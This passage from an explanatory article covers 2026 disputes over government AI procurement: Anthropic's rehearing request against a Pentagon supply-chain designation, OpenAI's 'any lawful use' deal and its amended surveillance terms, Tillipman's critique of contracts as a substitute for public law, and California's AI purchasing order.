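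Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the September decision stands, and Anthropic's victory in California does not return Claude to the department's systems.

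The department had a legitimate concern as a customer. A commander cannot safely plan an operation around software that may refuse an order, and a developer that updates its models could change their behaviour at a bad moment. The "any lawful use" requirement is a condition on the product, so if Anthropic rejected it, the department could end the agreement and buy from someone else.

Ending the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, under 1 per cent of its annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. The designation was a larger threat because it also put sales to other companies at risk. According to the California court, the original order banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later gave the court a much narrower reading, under which contractors could use Claude for non-defence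 work and could even write software for the department with it under a general licence, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Until then, a cautious contractor had reason to stop using Claude altogether.

The ruling may also affect other suppliers, since any developer that updates its models can influence them. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the precedent troubling for a similar reason. These suppliers might accept officials' next demand without arguing, and outsiders would then never learn of it.

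GSA and the Defense Department proposed similar terms within two months of each other. GSA published its version, heard objections and dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The Defense Department negotiated with one company under a three-day deadline and then excluded it. A civilian agency also has less need of a model that never refuses, so procedure was not the only difference. But publishing a draft of the military clause would at least have let other suppliers, officers and members of Congress discuss it before anyone had to give a final answer.

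### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but tied uses involving autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence to existing law and policy. It said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time. OpenAI published only part of the text and did not say whether the deal was an other transaction agreement or an ordinary contract.

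Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

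Public pressure changed a military contract within days, faster than any comment period could have. But the public had seen only extracts, and Altman announced the new terms himself on social media. Tillipman also found weaknesses in the new wording. The promise begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean it forbids only what the law already forbids. The word "intentionally" is also a problem. If an analyst asks the system to map a foreign group's contacts and the answer includes Americans, the department could call that an accidental result of a lawful task.

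### Can contracts replace public law?

Tillipman argues from such cases that contracts cannot do the work of public law on surveillance, weapons and intelligence. Her argument has several parts:

1. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. If one developer refuses to allow domestic surveillance, the government can turn to a competitor.
2. Officials and executives negotiate in private, so citizens and legislators cannot debate the terms beforehand and may never see them.
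3. Outside the courts, the government interprets the laws that the contract refers to. A supplier that disagrees must usually keep working and claim compensation later, by which time the surveillance or attack has already happened. Under an other transaction agreement, it may not have even that right unless it negotiated one.
4. Cancelling the contract removes the technology altogether but cannot undo a past use. During a war the government might also refuse to let the supplier leave.

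OpenAI's answer to the third point is that it runs its models on its own cloud systems and can update the software that blocks forbidden uses. Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection available, because it works at the moment of use. But she asks whether the safeguards would prevail if they blocked a lawful use, and Hegseth's memo implies that the department would want them removed.

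The best reply is that Congress often does nothing. If legislators have not written a rule on AI surveillance, removing the contract terms would leave only older laws, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, which apply with or without a contract. A negotiated limit is weak, but it adds to them. Contract conditions have also prepared the way for legislation. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industry, largely through conditions in government contracts. Congress banned discrimination by most larger employers 23 years later, and officials could draw on what they had learned in the meantime.

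The same history shows why Tillipman worries about durability. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors to take active steps to recruit without discrimination. The order lasted almost sixty years, until President Trump revoked it on his second day back in office in January 2025, but the statute Congress had passed remained in force.

Tillipman's own part in GSA's consultation suggests which subjects might suit procurement terms. She helped improve a clause about who owns government data and how suppliers protect it. Contracts can handle those subjects well because the agency and the supplier both know what they need and can each enforce the terms. But a limit on domestic surveillance protects people who have no part in the contract and cannot sue under it. If the supplier gives way, as it has a commercial reason to do, nobody else can enforce the limit.

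### California's order

California has used its purchasing power for different ends. On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed an executive order on the AI that the state buys. It gave officials 120 days to recommend certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Newsom also told the state's information security chief to review federal supply-chain designations, so that state agencies could keep buying from a company if California thought the federal government had excluded it improperly. He signed the order four days after the California court first blocked the designation of Anthropic.

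California is using the same tool as the federal government, and the same objections apply. A governor can issue such an order without a comment period, and a successor can revoke it in a day. By the test from the labour cases, California's certifications might come closer to regulation than GSA's final clause does, because a certification about a company's policies on bias or civil rights could cover its dealings with everyone, while GSA's duty of accuracy concerns how a model answers federal users. But California cannot declare a company a national security risk, and a supplier that refuses its terms loses only the state's business.

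Purchasing may also be the safest way for a state to influence AI while the federal government opposes state AI laws. In his December 2025 order against such laws, President Trump told the officials drafting legislation not to override the rules states set for their own purchases.

Suppliers that sell to both governments could still face conflicting demands. A federal official might see "ideological" content in a model that a company has adjusted to reduce bias for California. Both GSA drafts also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with non-federal rules, wording broad enough to cover a change made for California.
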